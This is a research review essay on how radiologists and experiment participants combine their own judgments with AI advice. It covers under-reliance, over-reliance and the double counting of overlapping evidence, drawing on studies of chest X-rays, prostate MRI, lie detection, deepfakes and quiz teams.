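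People sometimes benefit from help on hard tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to decide quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%. The researchers measured efficiency by comparing response times with and without help. Correct answers from the aid generally left efficiency unchanged, but the aid did help on difficult shapes. A person could meet a standard for speed without reaching the best possible accuracy, or the reverse.

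The analysis also left out four students who were right less than half the time when the 82% aid was wrong about a difficult shape. The researchers attributed this to the students' inattention, but it could also reflect sensible reliance. A student who was right on 75% of difficult shapes alone, and who used the aid perfectly, would be right on only about a third of the difficult shapes it got wrong. Excluding such students makes reliance look weaker than it was.

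### Where graded advice has helped

Graded advice has helped people in some experiments but not in others. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper cites several experiments in which people performed better with more than two levels of warning. In one, by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, alarms had four levels of urgency. In another, by St. John and Manes, the aid ranked possible target locations on five levels while people searched a display. Tatasciore and colleagues mention work by Wiczorek and Manzey on alarms that distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high".

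The difference may arise because these labels help people decide where to direct their effort. Someone searching a large display can start with the most likely location, and someone with several jobs to do can check only the doubtful alarms. Volunteers in the dot experiments had only one square to look at and as much time as they wanted, so a rating could help them only if they combined it with what they saw.

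The aid's reliability may also matter. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) compared two kinds of alarm at a simulated subway checkpoint. Students looked for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, and 30% of the bags contained one. The binary alarm gave "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Different groups worked with systems that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and everyone used both kinds of alarm.

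With the binary alarm, people's d' rose steadily with the system's reliability. With the graded alarm, it rose between 70% and 80% reliability but fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the system's own d' of 2.56. Zhou concludes that designers should use graded alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms for highly reliable systems.

The experiment supports the second half of that advice better than the first. The binary alarm was significantly better at 90% reliability, but neither alarm was significantly better at 70% or 80%. Each reliability group had only six people, so a single unusual group could have produced much of the pattern. In interviews, however, participants in the 70% group said they preferred the graded alarm because they wanted more information from a system that often made mistakes.

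A lack of information cannot explain the poor result at 90%. According to the paper's expected frequencies, about 89% of bags the graded alarm marked "Danger" would contain a forbidden item, compared with 43% of those marked "Warning", 22% of those marked "Possible safe" and 2% of those marked "Safe". Only about 16 bags in 100 would be marked "Warning" or "Possible safe", so a screener could have followed the system on the other 84 and spent her time on those 16. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion.

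The binary alarm produced one of the better results in this literature. Zhou estimates that most participants had a d' of roughly 2 without help. If so, the best use of a yes or no from the 90% system would raise d' to about 3.0, and participants reached about 2.8. The system also drew a red rectangle around any item it detected, so people could check that exact spot instead of comparing a yes or no with their impression of the whole bag. But Zhou did not get the estimate of 2 from a separate test without the aid, and excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, which would make the remaining group look better.

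## How radiologists combine X-rays with AI probabilities

In the dot experiments, the aid's mistakes were independent of the volunteer's. An AI that reads chest X-rays uses the same image as the radiologist, so the two may make related mistakes, and the radiologist often has information about the patient that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues tested how professionals handle both complications. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them past cases from a pool of 324 Stanford patients.

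The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and based its probabilities on the image alone.

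The participants had a better introduction to their AI than most users get. They read how accurate it was, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly, including one about what a probability of 80% means. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

To estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, the researchers needed the same person's opinion of the same patient with and without it. Thirty-three radiologists assessed 60 patients under all four combinations of information, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget each patient. The gap seems to have worked, because the AI's numbers changed the radiologists' reports in the session where they appeared but not in a later one. Another 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The other 159 saw each patient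 only once, so memory could not affect their reports, but the researchers could not compare the same radiologist's opinions of a patient with and without the AI.

The reports could not be checked against certain diagnoses, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mainly order it for patients they already suspect of having the disease. Instead, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York read every case with its clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest. By this standard, these were present about 15% of the time.

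### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random patient with the finding and a random patient without it, the AI gave the higher number to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Statistically combining the AI's numbers with the radiologists' unaided reports raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' reports contained information that the AI's numbers lacked.

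When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the probabilities they reported moved 18.3% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' verdict. Without the AI or the clinical history, their reported probabilities were an average of 22.6 percentage points from that verdict, counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%. The AI increased this distance by an estimated 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. The clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%, so radiologists could benefit from extra information of a familiar kind.

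Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data as yes-or-no answers, counting any reported probability above 50% as a yes. Across all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of about half a percentage point. Both figures are high because most patients don't have most of these findings, so "no" is usually right.

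The averages combine improvements in some cases with declines in others. Seeing the AI's probability of a finding improved radiologists' reports when it was below 20%, but made both their reports and their recommendations worse when it was in the middle of the range. The AI rarely gave probabilities above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such high probabilities affect radiologists.

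Agarwal and colleagues also grouped cases by what the radiologist had reported without the AI. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. This is weaker evidence, because some of the pattern could appear even if the AI had no effect. A report of 3% is sometimes low by chance, so the same radiologist will tend to give a higher figure on a second reading. The finding is usually absent in such cases, so the higher figure will usually be further from the verdict. Reports near 50% tend to come down on a second reading, which usually brings them closer to the verdict. Grouping cases by the AI's number avoids this problem, because the AI gives the same number every time.

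### The weights

Seeing the AI's number would not make someone do worse on average if they combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain AI predictions, which shows that they were combining the evidence wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their log-odds equation to the radiologists' reports. In the equation, b is the weight on what the AI's signal adds, and d is the weight on the radiologist's own view.

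It is hard to calculate how much the AI's signal should add to what a radiologist already knows. The researchers trained a program on cases that each had a radiologist's estimate made without the AI, the AI's probability, and the specialists' verdict. The program used the first two to estimate how likely the finding was. The AI's contribution is the difference, in log-odds, between the program's estimate and the radiologist's own.

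A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's would do a simpler calculation, comparing the AI's number with the base rate as if she had not seen the X-ray herself. The researchers fitted one version of the equation that assumes radiologists do this and two that assume they allow for the overlap. A lower misfit score means a version describes the reports better.

| Assumption about the radiologists | b (AI) | d (own view) | Misfit |
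|---|---|---|---|
| They treat the AI's evidence as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| They also take the patient's other findings into account | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version with independence fitted far better than the others. It implies that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and also wrongly treated it as independent of their own, an error called signal dependence neglect.

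As an illustration, take the earlier radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 30% while the AI puts it at 95%, with an even base rate. With the estimated weights, her calculation becomes:

AI: 0.26 × 2.94 = +0.77

radiologist: 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.75

The total is 0.02, so the AI's near-certain prediction only cancels out her mild doubt, and she ends at about 50%. If the two sources were independent, the correct probability would be 89%.

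The weight of 0.26 depends on using the radiologists' probabilities as they reported them. The researchers also tried replacing each probability reported without AI with how often the finding was actually present when radiologists gave that probability. The weights were then 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view, and the radiologist in the illustration would end at 77%. The version in which radiologists treat the two as independent still fitted best. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap than it does about how much they underweighted the AI.

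### Why double counting does harm and underweighting alone does not

Suppose a radiologist correctly judges what the AI's number adds and gives her own view full weight, but then moves her probability estimate only a quarter as far as she should. She orders a follow-up when the probability passes some threshold. If a quarter of the adjustment takes her past the threshold, the full adjustment would too, so a perfect user would also have changed every decision she changes. She misses some other changes she should have made, but in those cases she does no worse than she would have without the AI.

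Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any AI weight below 1, provided that d is exactly 1. When d is 0.88, a radiologist's own view moves towards 50% whenever the AI's number is on the screen. Judging by the participants' recommendations, a typical radiologist seems to treat a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, so her threshold for ordering a follow-up is one third. If she thinks a finding is 32% likely and the AI's number adds nothing, she will report 34% and order a follow-up that her own estimate doesn't justify. The shift is small, and the researchers consider 0.88 close enough to 1 to ignore the difference.

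Signal dependence neglect can do more damage. Suppose 15% of patients have a particular finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also says 30%, based only on the same shadow. This tells her nothing new, so she should stay at 30%. But 30% is twice the base rate, so the AI's number looks like new evidence of disease. If she gave it full weight, she would go up to 51%. With the estimated weights, she goes up to 37%, which is still enough to make her order a follow-up she would otherwise have skipped.

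She can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives higher numbers to shadows like this one, its 30% should lower her estimate, but she will raise it if she compares the 30% only with the base rate. The radiologists made this error when the AI's number was between 20% and 60%. On average, they gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although perfect use of the AI would have lowered them.

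The researchers sorted the cases by what would happen to someone who treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The table shows changes in distance from the specialists' verdict, in percentage points.

| Step suggested by assuming independence | Share of cases | Change with the AI | Change with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | 9.5 closer | 20.8 closer |
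| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | 3.2 further | 1.0 closer |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 further | 8.5 closer |

The gains in the top row and the losses in the other two rows almost exactly cancel when weighted by the number of cases. Ideal use of the AI's probabilities would have brought the average report about 8 points closer to the verdict, roughly a third of the total distance.

The fitted equation predicts the direction of all three changes but not their size. For the top row, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, but the researchers observed 9.5. Something else must have helped radiologists in those cases.

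Fear of lawsuits could also produce errors like these, if radiologists let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a rule in which the radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. The rule doesn't match what radiologists did, because they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which is when the AI helped them most. Some participants could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but they didn't use the AI clearly better than the rest.

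### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists do worse when they see an uncertain AI's probability, a hospital could withhold it in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for airspace opacity, which uses the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the probability. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 with or without the AI, and that the AI costs nothing.

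Few cases were assigned to a radiologist working with the AI. When the AI was confident that the opacity was absent, seeing its probability helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone did better than either the AI alone or radiologists who saw its probability.

The exact division depends on the cost of missing an opacity. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's number in many more cases once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would only confirm its decision.

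These savings would be hard to achieve in a hospital. The analysis treats one finding at a time, but a real X-ray may need checking for a dozen. If the AI's prediction is near-certain for the lungs but uncertain for the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image. She may also behave differently once she knows that the easy cases go to the AI, a possibility the experiment did not test.

One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued for clearly separating the roles of AI systems and radiologists. He and the physician Eric Topol made the case in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

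### How far the results extend

The specialists' verdict is an informed opinion, so if the AI detects a real opacity that they miss, the detection counts as an error. The researchers also tried standards based on the other participants' unaided reports. Against these, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether the reports drew on the clinical history. The claim that the AI was better than most radiologists therefore depends on whose opinion counts as correct. The alternative standards are not clearly fairer, because they may reward habits that participants share. The AI's average effect depends less on the choice of standard. Across the alternatives, it ranged from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse for radiologists without the clinical history.

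CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer systems are probably more accurate. Some may also read the clinical history, which would leave the radiologist with less information to add. Radiologists would not necessarily use a better AI more effectively, since people in the dot experiments wasted more of the evidence from a good aid than from a poor one.

The researchers preregistered their main comparisons but not how they would fit and choose between the updating models. When they repeated the fitting and selection for a wider set of findings, the version that assumes independence again fitted best, with weights of 0.26 and 1.07. The equation may still have the wrong form, since Kovach and colleagues found that partial adjustment described revisions better in the face experiment.

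Radiologists differ in how much weight they give their own reading and the AI's probability. On the two main findings, 48% of them improved with the AI. Martin found that how well radiologists know their own accuracy may partly explain who improved. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.7 points less. The link between calibration and gains was no longer statistically significant in several alternative analyses, including one that used the expected calibration error, so it needs confirming in new data.

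Experience with a particular AI may also change how radiologists use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) that radiologists using an AI in routine hospital work rejected fewer of its warnings about blood clots in the lungs by the second year.

### Prostate scans with biopsy results

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy judged from prostate MRI scans whether each of 75 patients had clinically significant cancer. The researchers had biopsy results for every patient, so their findings do not depend on a panel's opinion. The radiologists answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any suspicious areas. Because it gave no probability, the study shows how much weight experts give an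 AI's answer but not how they interpret its confidence.

The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time on their own and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. With only 75 patients, the gap between the AI and the assisted radiologists could be due to chance.

The radiologists' first answers conflicted with the AI's 181 times, and they changed 37 of them (20.4%). The AI was right in 29 of the 37 cases where they changed their answer (78%) and in 80 of the 144 where they kept it (56%). This suggests that they had some ability to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, but they still under-relied on it. They ended up with 93 right answers in these disagreements and would have had 109 if they had always followed the AI.

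At least 30 days later, the same radiologists saw their accuracy with and without the AI, as well as the AI's own accuracy. They then read 100 scans with the AI's answer visible from the start. They were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the AI, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. When they disagreed with the AI, they were right 35% of the time.

Fifty of these scans were repeats from the first study. On those, the radiologists' accuracy with the AI was 65.7% the first time and 64.7% the second, so the feedback and the new order brought no measurable improvement. The radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second, although they had seen the figures in between. Their complaints included false alarms in healthy tissue and poor results in one zone of the prostate. Suggestions for improving the AI included showing a probability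 of cancer.

Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' final answers by majority vote. In the first study, the vote was right for 55 of the 75 patients, compared with 52 for the AI alone. In the second, it was right for 75 of 100, compared with 76 for the AI. A vote cancels out some individual mistakes, including some bad decisions to overrule the AI, but it requires eight radiologists to read every scan.

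## When people follow AI advice too little, too much or about right

The radiologists and the volunteers in the dot experiments mostly gave the AI or aid too little weight. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets that give an idea of how typical this is. The datasets cover over 41,000 yes-or-no decisions, including diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting who would be rearrested. In every 100 decisions, the AI correctly contradicted the person about 21 times and wrongly contradicted them about 13 times. In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They ended up right in 17 to 18 of the 34 disagreements, and would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI.

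This average combines very different tasks. In some other experiments, people used an AI's advice about as well as they could have, and in others they followed it when they should have ignored it.

### Accusations of lying

How closely people follow advice can depend on what it says. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Participants rated each account on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and a second slider above it showed the rating of a fictitious AI. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for the rest, and all participants knew which figure applied to them.

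When the AI called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it called an account true, their ratings were on average 5 points closer to "lie". The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further participants' ratings were from the AI's.

Participants advised by the 89% AI were much less accurate than the AI itself. Given a random pair of one true account and one lie, the AI rated the true one higher 90% of the time, while participants did so 76% of the time. With the 54% AI, the figures were 54% for the AI and 57% for participants, which is not a reliable difference.

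The pattern that Loconte and colleagues attribute to confident accusations putting people off could also arise if people didn't react to confidence. Suppose a reader's own rating is +10 and she always moves halfway to the AI's. If the AI's rating is −10, she ends at 0, 10 points away from it. If the AI's rating is −40, she ends at −15, 25 points away, although she now agrees that the account is a lie. Her weight on advice is 0.5 in both cases. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that participants used the AI too little.

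Their reluctance to accept accusations may come from a habit that works well elsewhere. According to truth-default theory, which Loconte and colleagues discuss, people assume that others are honest because lies are fairly rare. Evidence that justifies 90% confidence that an account is a lie when half of all accounts are lies justifies only 50% confidence when one in ten is. Half of the accounts in the experiment were lies, but participants were told only that the accounts came from a collection containing both lies and truthful accounts.

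Participants also overrated themselves. Earlier research found that people without special training detect lies no better than chance. Yet when participants with the 89% AI compared their performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better), their average answer was 5.95. Across both groups, those who rated themselves more highly tended to depart further from the AI (correlation of 0.34).

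### Blood clots in the lungs

Radiologists in a US hospital system also seemed to accept an AI's negative readings more readily than its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham studied an AI that the hospitals introduced between 2019 and 2022 to check scans for blood clots in the lungs. When it detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area, but no confidence score. On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative readings and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive readings in the first year and 12% by the second.

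The gap between 97% and 84% mostly reflects how rare clots are. In every 1,000 scans, the AI flagged about 107, and radiologists rejected 17 of those flags. It cleared the other 893, and radiologists diagnosed a clot in 16 of them. They overruled about as many positive readings as negative ones, but 17 is a much larger share of 107 than 16 is of 893. Even a radiologist who ignored the AI and diagnosed clots in a random 10% of scans would agree with 90% of its negative readings and only 10% of its positive ones.

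Agreement rates also can't show who was right. If 16% of the flags were false alarms and radiologists rejected exactly those, they judged every flag correctly. If every flag was correct, they missed about one in six of the clots the AI found. The fall from 30% to 12% could also have several causes. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. The developer also improved the display over the years, and the hospitals' staff changed.

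Repeat scans offer a little more evidence. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. In 31% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot the second time, and in 65% neither did. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, neither found one on the second scan in 54% of cases. Judging by the percentages, though, these groups contained only about 26 and 48 patients. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans, so a different second result does not prove that the first reading was wrong.

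The averages don't show how widely radiologists differed. Some rejected half of the AI's flags and others rejected almost none, so the same hospital could have some radiologists who relied on the AI too little and others who relied on it too much.

### Noisy photographs

The clearest case of people using an AI well comes from a perceptual task. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted photographs into the same 16 categories as in their 2023 study. Three quarters of the photographs appeared alongside an AI's answer and confidence scores. Different groups worked with an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. Everyone learned the correct answer after each photograph.

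All three AIs improved people's accuracy, even the one that was less accurate than they were. The researchers compared the results with a ceiling that counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. To reach it, people would have to know whether to trust themselves or the AI every time they disagreed. People came close with all three AIs, partly because the AIs were also less accurate on photographs that people found hard. The more often both fail on the same photographs, the smaller the gap between the ceiling and what either achieves alone.

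Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects, rating their confidence made them think, and they got feedback. Feedback alone cannot explain the result, since the volunteers in the dot experiments also got it after every image and still fell well short.

The number of possible answers may matter too. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. With two possible answers, they are right in 84% of the cases where they agree. With 16, they rarely give the same wrong answer, so they are right in about 99% of those cases. A suggestion such as "bicycle" also lets the viewer check for wheels, while "mostly orange" gives her nothing new to look for. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but results from skin lesions fit it.

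### Skin lesions and fake videos

Clinicians also became much more accurate with AI probabilities in an earlier study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues. The study compared several ways of presenting an AI's output to people diagnosing skin lesions. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were dermatologists. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, seeing the AI's probability for each possible disease raised participants' accuracy from 63.6% to 77%. A prediction of whether the lesion was malignant did not help. Participants had to name the disease, and a malignancy prediction cannot distinguish one harmless condition from another, so this result does not show that they distrusted the prediction.

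A more recent study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, found much the same. In it, 41 clinicians sorted lesions into seven kinds, with and without probabilities from an AI called PanDerm. The table compares both studies with the dermatologists who judged only whether a lesion was malignant. The last column shows what share of the gap between people and the AI closed when people had its advice.

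| Choice | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or benign | 67.6% | 83.3% | 74.0% | 41% |
| Several diseases (2020) | 63.6% | 80.3% | 77% | 80% |
| Seven kinds of lesion (PanDerm) | 69% | 81% | 80% | 92% |

People gained more from the AI when they had more than two answers to choose from. The participants, images and AIs also differed, so the number of answers may not be the reason. Clinicians using PanDerm were only as accurate as PanDerm alone, so their own knowledge added little or nothing overall.

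Bad AI advice can worsen the performance of clinicians who benefit from good advice. Tschandl and colleagues found that a faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh and colleagues showed real and manipulated videos to 15,016 people online. People and the leading detection program were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the program's prediction were more accurate than either people or the program alone, though wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

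One group of 304 paid participants gave their own answer on a slider, then saw the program's probability and could change their answer. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports that their accuracy averaged 66%, while the program was right on 78% of the videos. Berger and colleagues reanalysed this group's data as one of ten datasets, and the participants also tended to keep their first answer when the program correctly contradicted it.

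The right balance may have changed since then. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites evidence that, in conditions like those online, unaided people can be close to chance at spotting fake images, audio and video. A viewer who can barely tell real from fake should give her own impression almost no weight. But she still needs to know how far to trust the detector, because detectors also make mistakes.

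### When wrong advice wins

People can follow an AI too readily when they know little themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI so that its advice was almost always wrong.

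In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it, and the share they declined fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

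Participants gave this AI more weight than it deserved. But following it may have seemed reasonable to them, because they knew few of the answers and had little reason to expect such bad advice. Three leading AI models that the researchers tested often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show that people will abandon "I don't know" for a bad answer, but they don't show that people would do so if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

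Radiologists, by contrast, have the image in front of them and can check the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

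The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category. The last column is a rough calculation for the final 40 mammograms, based on the other two columns.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The least experienced group did worse than that because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. They followed the advice in the wrong cases, but the totals do not show that they followed it too often, although the middle column looks like over-reliance and other researchers often cite it that way. To tell whether the suggestions helped or harmed the group overall, the researchers would also need to know how accurate its members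 were without them.

### Quiz questions

Experienced quiz players used AI advice very well while paying little attention to its confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 players competed in teams. On questions they discussed together, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and could then revise its own answer.

The teams' answers were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% of the time at the end, while a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final accuracy roughly matches the demanding ceiling from the noisy photographs, since at least one of the humans or AIs started with the right answer in 81.2% of cases. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

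One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions to find out why they changed their answers. Players relied on agreement with an AI in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on confidence scores in only 2.2%.

Ignoring the scores was sensible, because decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. One question asked for the element midway between boron (element 5) and fluorine (element 9) in the periodic table, which is nitrogen (element 7). One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

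Quiz players have two advantages over someone judging dots or faces. First, they often know that they don't have the answer. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in one, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Second, they can recognise a correct answer that they couldn't recall, or check the explanation against the question. Someone looking at a square of dots nearly always has some impression of the colour, and a confidence score may be the only clue to whether the aid is right this time.

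Agreement with an AI could still mislead the players. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### What separates the results

People follow advice more when a task is harder, but the effect can be small. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered first and could switch after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. With AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often when the aircraft was harder to see or they had less time. They switched about 1 point less often for each practice aircraft, out of five, that they had identified correctly. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so extra switching did not necessarily mean better decisions.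 In the dot experiments, people relied on the aid too little when the colours were hard to tell apart.

A person who is much less accurate than the AI should follow it more often, but people don't reliably do this. In one of the datasets from Berger and colleagues, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time, yet they relied on it too little. Across the datasets, stronger and weaker performers did not differ systematically in how they used the advice.

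Less experienced readers of medical images seem easier to sway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the AI had falsely flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 such readings. A novice who knows her limits should be influenced by the AI more than an expert is, and she will then accept more false alarms as well as more correct warnings.

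Feedback helps some people, though it wasn't enough for the volunteers judging dots. When the two AIs in the quiz disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end, after seeing many of their answers turn out right or wrong.

People were more careful with the film questions when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Those who could use the AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%, but people without the AI declined 41%. The consequences of a mistake can also push people towards a particular answer. People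 who fear making a false accusation have a reason to reject an AI's judgment that someone is lying, while those who fear missing a blood clot have a reason to accept an AI's warning.

Judging mammograms before seeing the AI's grade did little to protect radiologists from bad advice in a study led by Filippo Pesapane. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. The radiologists followed the altered grade in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they gave up a correct first answer for it in 33.9% of cases. The AI's influence in the first condition could have been smaller than 36.1% suggests, because some radiologists might have chosen the wrong grade anyway.

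Seeing the advice from the start does not ensure that people use it enough, either. The people sorting noisy photographs and those judging whether accounts were true both saw it from the start, but the first group used it well and the second used it too little.

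## Why people favour their own perception

Psychologists studied why people give advice too little weight long before they studied AI advisers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with human advisers. The explanations may not apply to AI. For example, people may suspect that a colleague has a motive to mislead them, or want to spare the colleague's feelings, but a classifier has no motives or feelings.

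### Knowing only one's own reasons

Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people discount advice because they know the evidence for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, which makes their own seem better supported. For example, a radiologist who suspects pneumonia can point to the shadow that made her suspect it, but she can't see what the AI's 95% confidence score is based on.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested what happens when people have no evidence of their own. Sixty-seven students estimated the calories in 20 foods. About half saw the name of each food, gave an estimate, saw five estimates from other people, and could then revise their own. The rest saw a letter in place of the name, along with six estimates from people who knew what the food was.

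The students who didn't know the food made more accurate final estimates, off by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who knew it. The informed students kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Although they had six opinions available, including their own, they did about as well as someone who averaged two picked at random. A simple average of all six would have been off by 55 calories.

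In a second experiment, the informed students no longer wrote down a first estimate, but the gap was the same, so knowing the food was enough to produce it. In a third experiment, students estimated blind and then learned the food's name. They changed about 80% of their estimates and became no more accurate, although their average confidence rose from 44% to 60%.

People can therefore combine opinions fairly well when none of them is their own. But the students who didn't know the food had neither an opinion of their own nor reasons for one, so the experiments can't separate the effect of having an opinion from the effect of having reasons for it.

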